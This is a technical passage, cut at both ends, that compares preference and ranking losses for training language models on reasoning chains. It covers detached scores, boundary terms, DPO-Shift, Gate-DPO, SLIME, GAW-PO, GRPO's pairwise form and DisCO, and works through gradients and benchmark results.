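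These methods also depend entirely on the label "correct", which is less reliable than "incorrect" when a wrong method can reach the right answer. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) considers checks that can prove a solution wrong but not right, such as a short list of unit tests that a faulty program may still pass. The method treats passing solutions as unlabelled and only pushes down failing ones, less strongly when fewer solutions in the group pass. The paper reports that this raised the chance of getting at least one correct solution in several attempts on code, logic and mathematics benchmarks.

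Whether to detach the wrong chains' scores depends on which labels are reliable. GSM8K suits the detached loss because its numerical answers make lucky successes rare. On multiple-choice algebra, where over half of Llama 7B's correct answers may be lucky, detaching the wrong chains discards the more reliable labels.

Imitating correct chains can also teach the model to ignore part of its input. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), an auxiliary model receives a question and its answer and writes the reasoning between them. Trained only on correct chains, it tended to ignore the answer and sometimes wrote reasoning that led to a different one. The paper adds a hinge loss that requires a minimum gap between the average scores of correct and wrong chains. Gradients flow through both averages, so this loss does lower the scores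 of wrong chains, but only until the gap reaches the minimum.

### Detached weights, baselines and reference points

The protection described above comes specifically from detaching the score of the worse chain in a comparison. Many training methods treat some quantity as a constant, but most of them still lower the probability of wrong chains.

A weight sets how strongly the loss acts on a chain or token. If the weight depends on the model, it usually has to be detached, or training can reduce the loss by changing the weight. DFT, a baseline in the experiments of Liu, Liu and colleagues, multiplies each token's supervised loss by the token's probability $p$. With $p$ detached, the gradient always raises the reference token's probability. If $p$ is not detached, the loss is $-p \log p$, which gets smaller as $p$ approaches zero. Training would then lower the probability of any reference token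 that starts below $1/e$, or about 37%.

If the weighted form of the detached loss is implemented as $-\sum_p \omega_p s_p$, with weights calculated from all four chains, the weights have to be detached too. If they pass gradients, n1 and n2 get gradients of +0.06 and +0.05 in the running example, because lowering the wrong chains' scores reduces the weights and therefore the loss. This restores the downward push on wrong chains, even though the formula has no explicit penalty on them.

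A weight can also reduce a penalty without removing it. *GAW-PO* (2026) multiplies each rejected token's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a separate weight, so that tokens unrelated to the error are penalized less while the rejected response as a whole still ranks below the chosen one.

A baseline is a value subtracted from the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward, which makes the updates less noisy. With rewards of 1 for correct chains and 0 for wrong ones, a wrong chain has no effect on the update if there is no baseline. Subtracting the average gives the wrong chain a negative weight, so the update pushes down the chain's probability.

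A reference point is a value from which the loss measures change. DPO's reference model is frozen, so p2 and n1 keep their reference margin of −20 throughout training, whereas a detached score is recalculated at every step. DPO still pushes n1 down, because gradients flow through n1's current log-probability. KTO's reference point $z_0$ changes during training, and KTO also detaches it, but for a different reason. If gradients flowed through $z_0$, the model could lower the loss on wrong chains by moving further from the reference model, which would raise $z_0$.

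POPO's reference point is a second copy of the model that changes slowly. At each step, the copy's parameters are updated to a weighted average, with 99.9% of the weight on their current values and 0.1% on the model's. After 1,000 steps, the starting model still contributes about 37% of the copy. Xu and Fang train the model to keep its internal representation of correct chains close to the copy's, and they detach the copy so that the gradient updates only the model.

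## Limiting how far wrong chains are pushed down

Detaching a wrong chain's score removes the direct push on it, but a loss can instead keep the push and limit it. Wang and colleagues tried this as their second constraint, to see whether lowering wrong chains slightly would work better than leaving them alone. Later methods weaken the push, reverse it for very improbable tokens, or offset it by raising the correct chain. All of them add at least one setting to tune that the detached loss doesn't have.

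### A boundary below the worst correct chain

The boundary version of the pooled loss adds a second exponential for every pair:

$$L_{\text{boundary}} = \log\Big\{1 + \sum_{p}\sum_{n}\big[e^{s_n - s_p} + e^{T_p - s_n}\big]\Big\}$$

As a wrong chain's score falls, the first exponential shrinks and the second grows. The two effects cancel at $s_n = (T_p + s_p)/2$. Above that point the loss lowers the wrong chain, and below it the loss raises the chain. Wang and colleagues wanted this boundary to lie a distance $\beta$ below the lowest-scoring correct chain, whose score is $s_{\min}$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to DPO's.) Solving $(T_p + s_p)/2 = s_{\min} - \beta$ gives

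$$T_p = 2s_{\min} - 2\beta - s_p$$

$T_p$ differs between correct chains, but the boundary is the same for all of them. In the running example, the worst correct chain is p2, at −0.9, so with $\beta = 0.15$ the boundary is −1.05. This corresponds to a typical token probability of 35%, compared with 41% for p2. Both wrong chains are still above the boundary, so the loss pushes them down, but less than the plain pooled loss does.

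| Loss | p1 | p2 | n1 | n2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled | −0.30 | −0.50 | +0.46 | +0.34 |
| With boundary, $T$ detached | −0.22 | −0.37 | +0.23 | +0.10 |
| With boundary, $T$ not detached | −0.32 | 0.00 | +0.23 | +0.10 |

The last two rows differ because $T$ contains the scores of correct chains. Wang and colleagues treat $T$ as a constant in their published gradient but don't mark it as one in the loss formula, although they mark detached scores explicitly in their other loss. Copying the loss formula and using automatic differentiation gives the last row, in which p2, the correct chain that most needs raising, gets almost no push. The four gradients in that row also sum to zero, so all the scores can fall together without raising the loss, the same weakness as in the unconstrained losses. It is better to detach $T$, because the gradients then sum to −0.27, a net upward push.

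"Boundary" is a slightly misleading name. Substituting $T_p$ and writing $B$ for the boundary turns a pair's two exponentials into

$$2e^{B - s_p}\cosh(s_n - B)$$

which is symmetric around $B$. The loss therefore pulls wrong chains towards $B$ from both sides, and the pull grows quickly with distance. Suppose n1 scored −3 instead of −0.5. Its gradient would be −0.69, while p1 and p2 would get only −0.05 and −0.09. The model would then be training hardest on a wrong chain that it almost never writes. Freshly sampled chains seldom score that low, but a chain from another model or an earlier stage of training might.

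The boundary also depends on a single correct chain, so one bad label can move it. If p2 is the 3 × 8 shortcut and a judge relabels it as wrong, p1 is the only chain still labeled correct and the boundary rises from −1.05 to −0.55. The loss would then raise n2, which is at −0.8, instead of lowering it.

When chains have ratings, each chain's boundary is $\beta$ below the lowest score among the chains that should outrank it. With the order p1, p2, n1, n2, the boundary is −0.55 for p2 and −1.05 for both n1 and n2.

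### Choosing β, and what the boundary adds

When Wang and colleagues varied $\beta$ from −0.8 to 0.8, accuracy first rose and then fell. They explain that a small $\beta$ doesn't separate good chains from bad ones, while a large one lets the scores of the worse chains drop until the model writes poorly. For the main experiments, they tried eleven values from 0 to 0.5 and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. This was 0.15 in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, and 0.05, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.40 in the other four. The validation sets for GSM8K and AQUA-RAT have only 400 questions, so an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from the exceptions.

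The table compares the boundary loss with rejection-sampling fine-tuning and the detached loss. The answer-label columns average GSM8K, AQUA-RAT and ECQA.

| Model | Rejection sampling, answer labels | Detached, answer labels | Boundary, answer labels | Rejection sampling, GSM8K-RANK | Boundary, GSM8K-RANK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 7B | 48.3% | 48.6% | 48.5% | 25.1% | 26.1% |
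| Llama 2 7B | 50.3% | 50.5% | 50.1% | 28.3% | 29.1% |
| Llama 13B | 51.8% | 51.7% | 51.9% | 28.2% | 29.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.8% | 54.3% | 54.4% | 34.5% | 35.5% |
| Average | 51.0% | 51.3% | 51.2% | 29.0% | 29.9% |

With answer labels, the boundary loss is no better than the detached one, so searching for $\beta$ brings no benefit. With ratings, the boundary loss beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning on all four models by 0.8 to 1.0 points, or about eight of the 919 test questions. The consistent gain is encouraging, though accuracy varied by around a point between training runs on three of the four models.

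It is less clear whether the boundary itself explains the improvement. Wang and colleagues ran the fully detached ranked loss only on Llama 7B, where it reached 25.7%, four fewer correct answers than with the boundary loss. The two constraints also produced similar assessment accuracy (81.4% with the boundary and 79.9% with detached RRHF) and similar perplexity on correct chains (1.37 and 1.35). Allowing training to lower the scores of wrong chains slightly seems to have had very little effect on the ranking.

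### Raising the correct chain at the same time

Instead of limiting the push on the wrong chain, a loss can add a separate reward for keeping the correct chain likely. The usual form adds the correct chain's average log-probability to DPO:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\, s_{\text{correct}}$$

The added term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the correct chain, weighted by an extra hyperparameter, $\lambda$. It penalizes a joint fall in the two chains' log-probabilities, which DPO does not. For example, if the summed log-probabilities of p2 and n1, with 50 tokens each, both fall by 100, the DPO loss doesn't change, but the added term with $\lambda = 1$ increases the total loss by 100/50 = 2.0.

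The likelihood term's gradient also stays the same size after DPO's has nearly vanished. With DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1, the gradient on p2's summed log-probability starts at −0.05 from DPO and −0.02 from the likelihood term. Once the margin has improved by 40, DPO's gradient has shrunk to −0.002, while the likelihood term's is still −0.02.

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test on reasoning. In each round, the model samples chains for the training questions, an answer check sorts them into correct and wrong, and training on the resulting pairs produces the model for the next round. Over four rounds, the accuracy of Llama 2 70B Chat on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. In an ablation with a single round, accuracy was 73.1% with the likelihood term and 61.8% without it. These accuracies no longer reflect what models can do, but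 the 11-point gain from adding the likelihood term is far larger than any difference in the comparisons of ranking losses on the small Llama models.

Part of that gain may come from ordinary supervised training on good chains, apart from any effect the likelihood term has on stability. Adding such a term also doesn't always prevent damage. All the ranking losses that damaged the small Llama models were combined with supervised training on the reference solution, and RRHF still cut Llama 7B's accuracy to 7.5%. The supervised term may have failed there because it protected only one reference text per question, not the sampled correct chains, or because the ranking losses had no reference model.

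Like other training on correct chains, the term can also narrow the model's output and reinforce lucky shortcuts.

### Shrinking the wrong chain's log-ratio

*DPO-Shift* leaves the correct chain alone and multiplies the wrong chain's log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(c_{\text{correct}}) - f\rho(c_{\text{wrong}})]\big)$$

The downward push is then $f$ times the upward push. Even a factor close to 1 changes which outcomes the loss favours. Suppose p2 and n1 have summed log-probabilities of −38 and −30, with log-ratios of +7 and −5. If both log-probabilities then fall by 100, plain DPO's loss stays at 0.26, but with $f = 0.95$ it rises from 0.27 to 0.41. With $f = 1.05$ it drops from 0.26 to 0.16, so training can reduce the loss by making both chains improbable. This probably explains why Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text when the developers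 trained it with $f = 1.05$.

The paper also derives the effect of one small training step. Compared with DPO, the preferred response gains extra log-probability in proportion to $1 - f$ and to the inner product of the two responses' gradients. That product was positive for 71% of test pairs from the chat dataset UltraFeedback, because preferred and rejected responses are usually similar. The drawback is a smaller margin between the two responses.

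With $f = 0.95$, the likelihood of preferred responses recovered, with a perplexity of 4.5 compared with 19.0 after DPO. But the same setting didn't beat DPO on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark on which a judge model grades answers out of ten. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 6.44 to DPO's 6.51, and with Qwen 2 7B, both scored 6.88. Of the 16 fixed or gradually changing factors in the comparison, seven beat DPO on the Llama model and three on the Qwen model. The best of 16 factors, when picked on the benchmark itself, will usually beat the baseline.

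A constant factor treats a fluent wrong chain and a nearly impossible one alike. Gate-DPO, from *Gradient-Gated DPO*, replaces $f$ with a gate that depends on how probable the rejected response currently is:

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[e^{s_{\text{wrong}}} - \tau]\big)$$

Here $e^{s_{\text{wrong}}}$ is the response's typical token probability. The default threshold $\tau$ is 0.10, and $\alpha = 50$ makes the transition steep. Like other weights that depend on the model, the gate has to be detached. It adds almost no computation, because training needs the token probabilities anyway.

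At these settings, the gate is fully open at scores of −0.5 and −1.2 and half closed at −2.3. At −3 it lets through 8% of the log-ratio. The boundary in the running example was −1.05, so Gate-DPO lets wrong chains fall much further than that before it acts. It might not have helped with RRHF, where the damage occurred while the correct chains still had a typical token probability of 56%.

Because the gate sits inside the sigmoid, it also affects the correct chain. Suppose n1 has fallen to a score of −3 and a log-ratio of −125, and p2 has fallen almost as far, to a log-ratio of −113. DPO gives both chains a weight of 0.23. Gate-DPO gives p2 a weight of nearly 1 and n1 a weight of 0.08, which is the correction the model needs. The gate is less helpful if only n1 has fallen. DPO would stop updating both chains because the margin is already huge, but the gate shrinks that margin inside the sigmoid,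 so Gate-DPO keeps lowering n1 with a weight of 0.02 and raising p2 with a weight of 0.28.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model's log-probability for preferred responses fell by 11.9 under DPO and 10.6 under DPO-Shift, but rose by 1.2 under Gate-DPO. For unrelated responses, it fell by 27.6 under DPO and 1.4 under Gate-DPO. The margin grew by 8.5 under Gate-DPO, compared with 14.5 under DPO. Gate-DPO raised the probability of preferred responses in all eight combinations of four models and two chat datasets.

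A second version of the gate uses the tenth percentile of the response's token probabilities and a threshold of 0.005. With $\alpha = 50$, it always leaves at least 44% of the push in place, yet it protected the preferred responses just as well, with a gain of 1.3. So shutting off the push almost completely doesn't seem necessary, at least on these data.

Neither method has results on reasoning benchmarks. The only evidence that Gate-DPO improves answers is judge models' choices on 30 chat prompts. The gated versions won every comparison, with win rates between 52% and 69%, but 30 prompts are too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

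### Treating the tokens of a wrong chain differently

A wrong chain can have a respectable average and still contain a few tokens that training has made almost impossible. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, put a soft floor under each token of the rejected response:

$$L_{\text{floor}} = \lambda_l \cdot \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{j} \Big[\log\big(1 + e^{-\log P(c_j) - \delta}\big)\Big]^{2.5}$$

$P(c_j)$ is conditioned on the question and the earlier tokens, which the notation omits. With $\delta = 1.25$, the penalty starts to matter at a probability of around 29% and grows steeply below that. SLIME combines the floor with a likelihood term on the preferred response and a ranking term that stops widening the margin between average log-probabilities once it reaches 1.5.

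For p1 and n1, whose margin is 0.1, the ranking term's gradient pushes each of n1's tokens down with a strength of 1.2 (before division by length). The floor's gradient pushes a token up with a strength of 0.01 at a probability of 90%, 0.07 at 29% and 1.5 at 1%. The net push is therefore downward for tokens with a probability above about 1.6% and upward for tokens below it.

Some tokens in a reasoning chain are improbable from the start, such as the first word of a new step, and SLIME's floor would train the model to write them more often even when they begin a wrong turn. The opening "But" quoted earlier had a log-probability of −6.69, where the floor pushes up with a strength of 3.2. The target margin is also a problem. Scores cannot exceed zero, so a margin of 1.5 requires the wrong chain's score to fall below −1.5, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 22%. Afanasyev and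 Iov chose these settings for chat data, and a sensible margin for sampled chains of thought would presumably be much smaller.

SLIME was tested only on chat, using three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. It scored 0.6 to 1.0 points above DPO on MT-Bench. In the ablation on Gemma 3 4B, most of this gain came from the likelihood term.

| Version | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- |
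| Full SLIME | 6.15 |
| without the likelihood term | 5.21 |
| without the floor | 5.74 |
| with the floor's exponent at 2.0 | 5.76 |
| with the floor's exponent at 3.0 | 5.66 |

The floor helped at an exponent of 2.5, but made no difference at 2.0 and may have hurt at 3.0. Because the benefit disappears when the exponent changes by 0.5 in either direction, it could be noise. SLIME also has seven settings, which is a lot to tune for a small gain.

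SLIME's floor looks only at a token's probability. *GAW-PO* instead estimates whether penalising a token would work against the preferred response. Before training, it computes the gradient that would make each rejected token more likely, and takes the inner product with the gradient for the preferred response in the same pair. It does the same with the average gradient over all preferred responses, and keeps the larger result, $a_t$. The weight on the token is

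$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{a_t}{\max_{t'} |a_{t'}|}\right)$$

and DPO then uses the weighted sum of the rejected tokens' log-ratios. In the $300 crayon chain, the tokens of 3 × 64 = 192 should get low weights because the correct chain needs the same step, and the mistaken "+ 8" should get a high one. The paper describes weights near 1 for conflicting tokens, but the formula can only produce values between 0.27 and 0.73. Every rejected token therefore gets a smaller penalty than under DPO, and the average weight was 0.49.

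This method has results on reasoning, although the training data were 209,000 general preference pairs, not chains with answer labels. A seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model averaged 42.0% on 11 benchmarks with GAW-PO and 41.0% with DPO. That comparison isn't fair, because GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high as DPO's. With equal learning rates, the two methods performed similarly at ordinary values of DPO's $\beta$. They differed when $\beta$ was very small, which lets the model move far from the reference. At $\beta = 0.002$, the model trained with DPO lost almost all its ability, while the one trained with GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.8%.

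Two controls at that setting show how much the choice of tokens matters. One gives every rejected token the average weight of 0.489, and the other draws the weights at random.

| Benchmark | GAW-PO | Equal weights | Random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 76.6% | 76.7% | 76.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.8% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 17.5% | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 67.8% | 65.0% | 64.0% |
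| HumanEval+ (programming) | 75.4% | 62.4% | 53.9% |
| Average of all 11 | 47.8% | 45.7% | 44.5% |

On mathematics, changing which tokens got the smaller penalties made no difference. All three versions did far better than the model before preference training, which scored 67.7% on MATH and 5.7% on AIME 2024. Equal weights are equivalent to DPO-Shift with $f = 0.489$, so this control is also the best evidence that a constant factor can work for reasoning. A constant factor needs no extra computation, whereas GAW-PO's weights took 63 GPU-hours to compute, compared with 40 for a training run.

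HumanEval+ alone accounts for more than half of GAW-PO's lead over equal weights, and the lead there is fragile. In a variant that replaced the single average gradient with the averages of two clusters, the HumanEval+ score fell to 63.0%, about the level of equal weights. Selecting tokens may still matter more when correct and wrong chains share many steps, as sampled solutions to one question do. Testing this would require repeating the controls on such chains.

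### High, middling and very low scores

The table shows one wrong chain at three scores, with correct chains at −0.4 and −0.9 as in the running example. For SLIME, the wrong chain is paired with the better correct chain, and the entries assume that all the wrong chain's tokens are equally probable. For the methods based on DPO, the push on both chains also shrinks as the margin between them grows beyond the reference model's, so percentages in the table give the downward push on the wrong chain relative to the upward push on the correct one.

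| Method | High score (−0.5) | Middling score (−1.2) | Very low score (−3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled loss, no limit | lowers it | lowers it | lowers it weakly |
| Wrong scores detached | no direct push | no direct push | no direct push |
| Boundary term, $\beta = 0.15$ | lowers it | raises it slightly | raises it strongly |
| DPO with a likelihood term, $\lambda = 1$, 50-token chains | lowers it, 71% at first, less as the margin grows | lowers it, 71% at first, less as the margin grows | lowers it, 71% at first, less as the margin grows |
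| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | lowers it, 95% | lowers it, 95% | lowers it, 95% |
| Gate-DPO, whole-response gate | lowers it, 100% | lowers it, 100% | lowers it, 8% |
| SLIME | lowers it | lowers it | raises it |
| GAW-PO | lowers it, 27–73% per token | lowers it, 27–73% per token | lowers it, 27–73% per token |

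## Using ranking losses in reinforcement learning

GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowers the scores of wrong chains without detaching those scores or setting a boundary below them. According to *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek introduced it in its *DeepSeekMath* paper, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) calls it a dominant method for training on answers that a program can check. With right-or-wrong rewards, its update compares every correct chain with every wrong one, as a ranking loss can, though GRPO isn't usually presented as one.

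### One GRPO update

GRPO samples a group of $K$ chains for a question from the current model and gives each chain $c_i$ a reward $r_i$, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the chain's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

The table works this out for the running example, first with the usual labels and then with p2 relabelled as wrong.

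| | p1 | p2 | n1 | n2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus the mean, 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Advantage | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward, p2 relabelled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus the mean, 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Advantage | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Training may take several gradient steps on one batch of chains, so GRPO keeps the probabilities from the model that sampled them. For token $j$ of chain $i$, let $u_{ij}$ be the token's current probability divided by its probability under that old model. GRPO maximises

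$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|c_i|}\sum_{j} \min\big(u_{ij}A_i,\; \text{clip}(u_{ij}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A_i\big)$$

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. The original version also subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, which several later variants drop.

The rewards, their mean and standard deviation, and the old model's probabilities are constants in the gradient. Gradients flow only through the current model's probabilities, in both correct and wrong chains.

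Before the first step, every ratio is 1, and the gradient of $J$ with respect to a chain's average log-probability is $A_i/K$. GRPO therefore acts on the same score as the losses of Wang and colleagues. In the running example, the gradients of the GRPO loss are −0.25 on p1 and p2 and +0.25 on n1 and n2. The pooled loss has gradients of larger magnitude on p2 and n1 because the model ranks them wrongly, but GRPO's gradients don't depend on the current ranking.

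Clipping matters from the second step on. As *Learn from the Gap* (2026) explains, only one of the two branches inside the minimum passes a gradient. The objective stops rewarding a token in a correct chain once its ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$, and stops penalising a token in a wrong chain once its ratio is below $1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that started at a probability of 50% is no longer pushed up past 60% in a correct chain, or pushed down past 40% in a wrong one. Each limit applies in only one direction, so if a token in a wrong chain becomes more likely during the update, its penalty continues and even grows.

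Some training runs take just one step per batch. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) notes that the ratio is then fixed at 1, so clipping has no effect.

### Every correct chain against every wrong one

Let $p$ be the share of correct chains in the group. With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the two possible advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

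Correct chains make up a share $p$ of the group, and $p$ times their advantage is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Wrong chains make up the share $1-p$, and multiplying by their advantage gives the same number with a minus sign. The objective for the question is therefore

$$J = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(\bar u_{\text{correct}} - \bar u_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where $\bar u$ is the average clipped ratio over the chains with that label. A difference between two averages equals the average difference over all pairs, so this is a comparison of every correct chain with every wrong one. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, write out the sum over pairs.

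All pairs in a group have equal weight. In a group of eight, the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 0.50 when four chains are correct and 0.33 when one or seven are. As with the ranking losses, a question contributes nothing when all its chains have the same label. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates this with a hard question that the model first solves on its tenth attempt, so all the chains in a group of eight would be incorrect.

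The square root looks as if it neglects hard and easy questions, but that depends on the goal. The probabilities of all possible chains sum to one, so a small change in the model can't change their total. It follows that the gradients of $\log P(c)$ cancel when averaged over freshly sampled chains. If $\bar g_{\text{correct}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average gradients for the two labels, and $p$ is now the model's true chance of answering correctly,

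$$p\,\bar g_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,\bar g_{\text{wrong}} = 0, \qquad p\,\bar g_{\text{correct}} = \nabla p$$

Subtracting one average from the other gives

$$\bar g_{\text{correct}} - \bar g_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

Comparing correct with wrong chains therefore raises the total probability of correct answers, including those that the model didn't sample. To maximise average accuracy, the comparison has to be weighted by $p(1-p)$, which cancels the denominator. GRPO uses the square root of this weight, which gives hard questions more weight. The identity is exact only when the chains are sampled from the current model, the updates are unclipped and the log-probabilities are summed. GRPO divides the log-probabilities by length, so it follows this direction only approximately.

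The table shows how much more weight an update gives to raising accuracy on a question the model answers correctly 1% of the time than on one it answers correctly 50% of the time.

| Weight on the comparison | Quantity it maximises | Ratio with very large groups | Ratio with groups of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $p(1-p)$ | accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as in GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 5 | 1.4 |
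| 1 | log-odds of a right answer | 25 | 2.0 |

The ratios in the last column are much smaller because, when the model answers a question correctly only 1% of the time, its eight chains are usually all wrong. Changing the weight can't help when there is no correct chain to compare with the wrong ones.

### Whether GRPO is a form of DPO

The pairwise form resembles DPO, and Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO is "secretly" doing the same thing as DPO. They start by defining a contrastive loss broadly, as any loss whose gradient raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones, whatever coefficients it gives each token. GRPO and DPO both fit this definition, but so do RRHF and the pooled loss, which behave quite differently from DPO.

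Wu and colleagues also tested GRPO with groups of two chains, the smallest possible size. The advantages are then +1 and −1 if the labels differ and zero if they agree, so each usable group is a single preference pair. They report that this version kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16 chains, using 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time. This suggests that GRPO does not need an accurate estimate of the mean reward, since two chains are far too few to provide one.

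Their explanation is that subtraction reduces noise. The same model wrote both chains for the same question, so their gradients share random variation that partly cancels. If the two gradients are equally noisy, their difference has lower variance than a single gradient only when their correlation exceeds 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, it has 40% of the variance of a single gradient. The similarity that causes lazy likelihood displacement can therefore also make the update less noisy.

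Group size changes how much weight GRPO gives each question. Wu and colleagues' own derivation shows this, although they say that group size affects only how accurately GRPO estimates the contrast. In two-sample GRPO, a chain's advantage averaged over many pairs is $r - p$, without the division by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ that larger groups approach. The comparison then has weight $p(1-p)$, so two-sample GRPO maximises accuracy and gives hard questions relatively less weight than 16-sample GRPO does.

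Small groups also waste chains on hard questions. If the model is right 5% of the time, only 9.5% of pairs have one correct and one incorrect chain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends pairs mainly for questions with pass rates of 30 to 70%.

A formal proof comes from Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*. They consider right-or-wrong rewards, no clipping and log-probabilities of whole responses. Under these conditions, both gradients are sums over pairs of

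$$\nabla \log P(c_{\text{correct}}) - \nabla \log P(c_{\text{wrong}})$$

and every pair has a positive weight. GRPO gives all pairs in a group the same weight, while DPO gives more weight to pairs whose margin has improved least.

The proof is sound, but Truong and colleagues also conclude that the two methods share an optimisation direction. That holds for a single pair, but with several pairs, positive weights can change the direction of the summed gradient. Suppose one pair would raise a parameter by 1 and another would lower it by 0.5. Weights of 1 and 1 raise the parameter by 0.5, but weights of 0.2 and 1 lower it by 0.3. The two methods' sums point the same way at the start of training, when the model equals DPO's reference and every DPO weight is the same, but their directions diverge as the margins change.

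The proof also leaves out GRPO's division by length, which DPO doesn't use.

Truong and colleagues' experiments also show that a shared set of pairs doesn't guarantee similar results. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve problems with search and programming tools. Ordinary DPO on whole attempts scored 61.6% on Bamboogle, a set of search questions, and 30.0% on AIME 2024. Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for agents that use tools, scored 69.6% and 40.0%. Their full method, which also compares intermediate steps and emphasises hard pairs, scored 81.6% and 50.0%. Their training samples four new attempts per question from the current model and keeps only the best and worst, even though they present DPO as a way to avoid repeated sampling.

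Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, uses a counterexample to conclude the opposite. Four responses have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the GRPO group contains only the first two, their advantages are +1 and −1, a gap of 2. With all four in the group, the gap between those two falls to about 0.9. DPO's weight on a pair depends only on those two responses and the model, so no rearrangement can turn one objective into the other.

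The second response's advantage also changes, from −1 to about +0.4, so adding two worse responses makes GRPO raise the probability of a response that it would otherwise make less likely. This can't happen with right-or-wrong rewards, because correct chains always have positive advantages and wrong chains always have negative ones. Under those rewards, the rest of the group changes only the weight shared by all the group's pairs.

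The three results are therefore compatible. GRPO and DPO compare the same pairs when rewards are binary (right or wrong), but they weight the comparisons differently. Gaikwad requires more than shared pairs to call two objectives the same. Gaikwad's program checked 33 methods and placed ten, including DPO but not GRPO, in one class.

GRPO differs more from any pairwise loss when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that, in this case, the GRPO update for groups larger than two is not the gradient of any objective. If every response in a group is rewarded because at least one succeeded, subtracting the group's mean reward removes that shared reward completely.

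### DisCO

In *DisCO*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the pairwise form to design a different loss. They call the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ a difficulty bias because it gives little weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. When they removed the factor from GRPO, the share of questions with all answers correct rose faster and the share with none correct fell faster. They describe the same bias in Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and so has the weight $p(1-p)$. But $p(1-p)$ is the weight that maximises average accuracy, so whether it is a bias depends on how much extra value one puts on hard questions.

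DisCO removes both the factor and clipping. Its score can be either the average log-probability per token or the average ratio of each token's current probability to its old one. The basic version maximises the unweighted average margin over all pairs.

Average comparisons can hide one bad chain. In an example from Li, Lin and colleagues, a correct chain scores 0.5, one wrong chain scores 0.9 and 99 wrong chains score 0.001. The correct chain wins 99 of its 100 comparisons, so assessment accuracy is 99%, but a wrong chain still has the highest score. The full version of DisCO therefore concentrates on the highest-scoring wrong chains:

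$$J_{\text{DisCO}} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p}\tau \log\Big[\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n} e^{(s_n - s_p)/\tau}\Big]$$

Again, $p$ labels a correct chain, and $|P|$ and $|N|$ are the numbers of correct and wrong chains. A wrong chain's share of the downward push is proportional to $e^{s_n/\tau}$, so when $\tau$ is small, most of the push falls on the highest-scoring wrong chain. The table compares loss gradients for the running example.

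| Loss | p1 | p2 | n1 | n2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, first step | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Pooled | −0.30 | −0.50 | +0.46 | +0.34 |
| DisCO, $\tau = 0.1$ | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.95 | +0.05 |
| DisCO, $\tau = 10$ | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.51 | +0.49 |

The last row uses the value of $\tau$ that Li, Lin and colleagues used with average log-probabilities, and it gives the two wrong chains almost equal weights. Even in their 100-chain example, the top-scoring wrong chain would get 1.1% of the push at $\tau = 10$, against 1.0% with equal weights. At $\tau = 0.1$ it would get 99%. They report that the full version beat the basic one on average in every setting. If their code follows the formula, focusing on high-scoring wrong chains can hardly explain that improvement, at least when the score is the average log-probability.

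The formula also lacks the 1 inside the pooled loss's logarithm. As a result, the total push on each side stays the same however wide the margins become. To prevent damage, DisCO limits how far the model can move from the one that sampled the current chains. It subtracts

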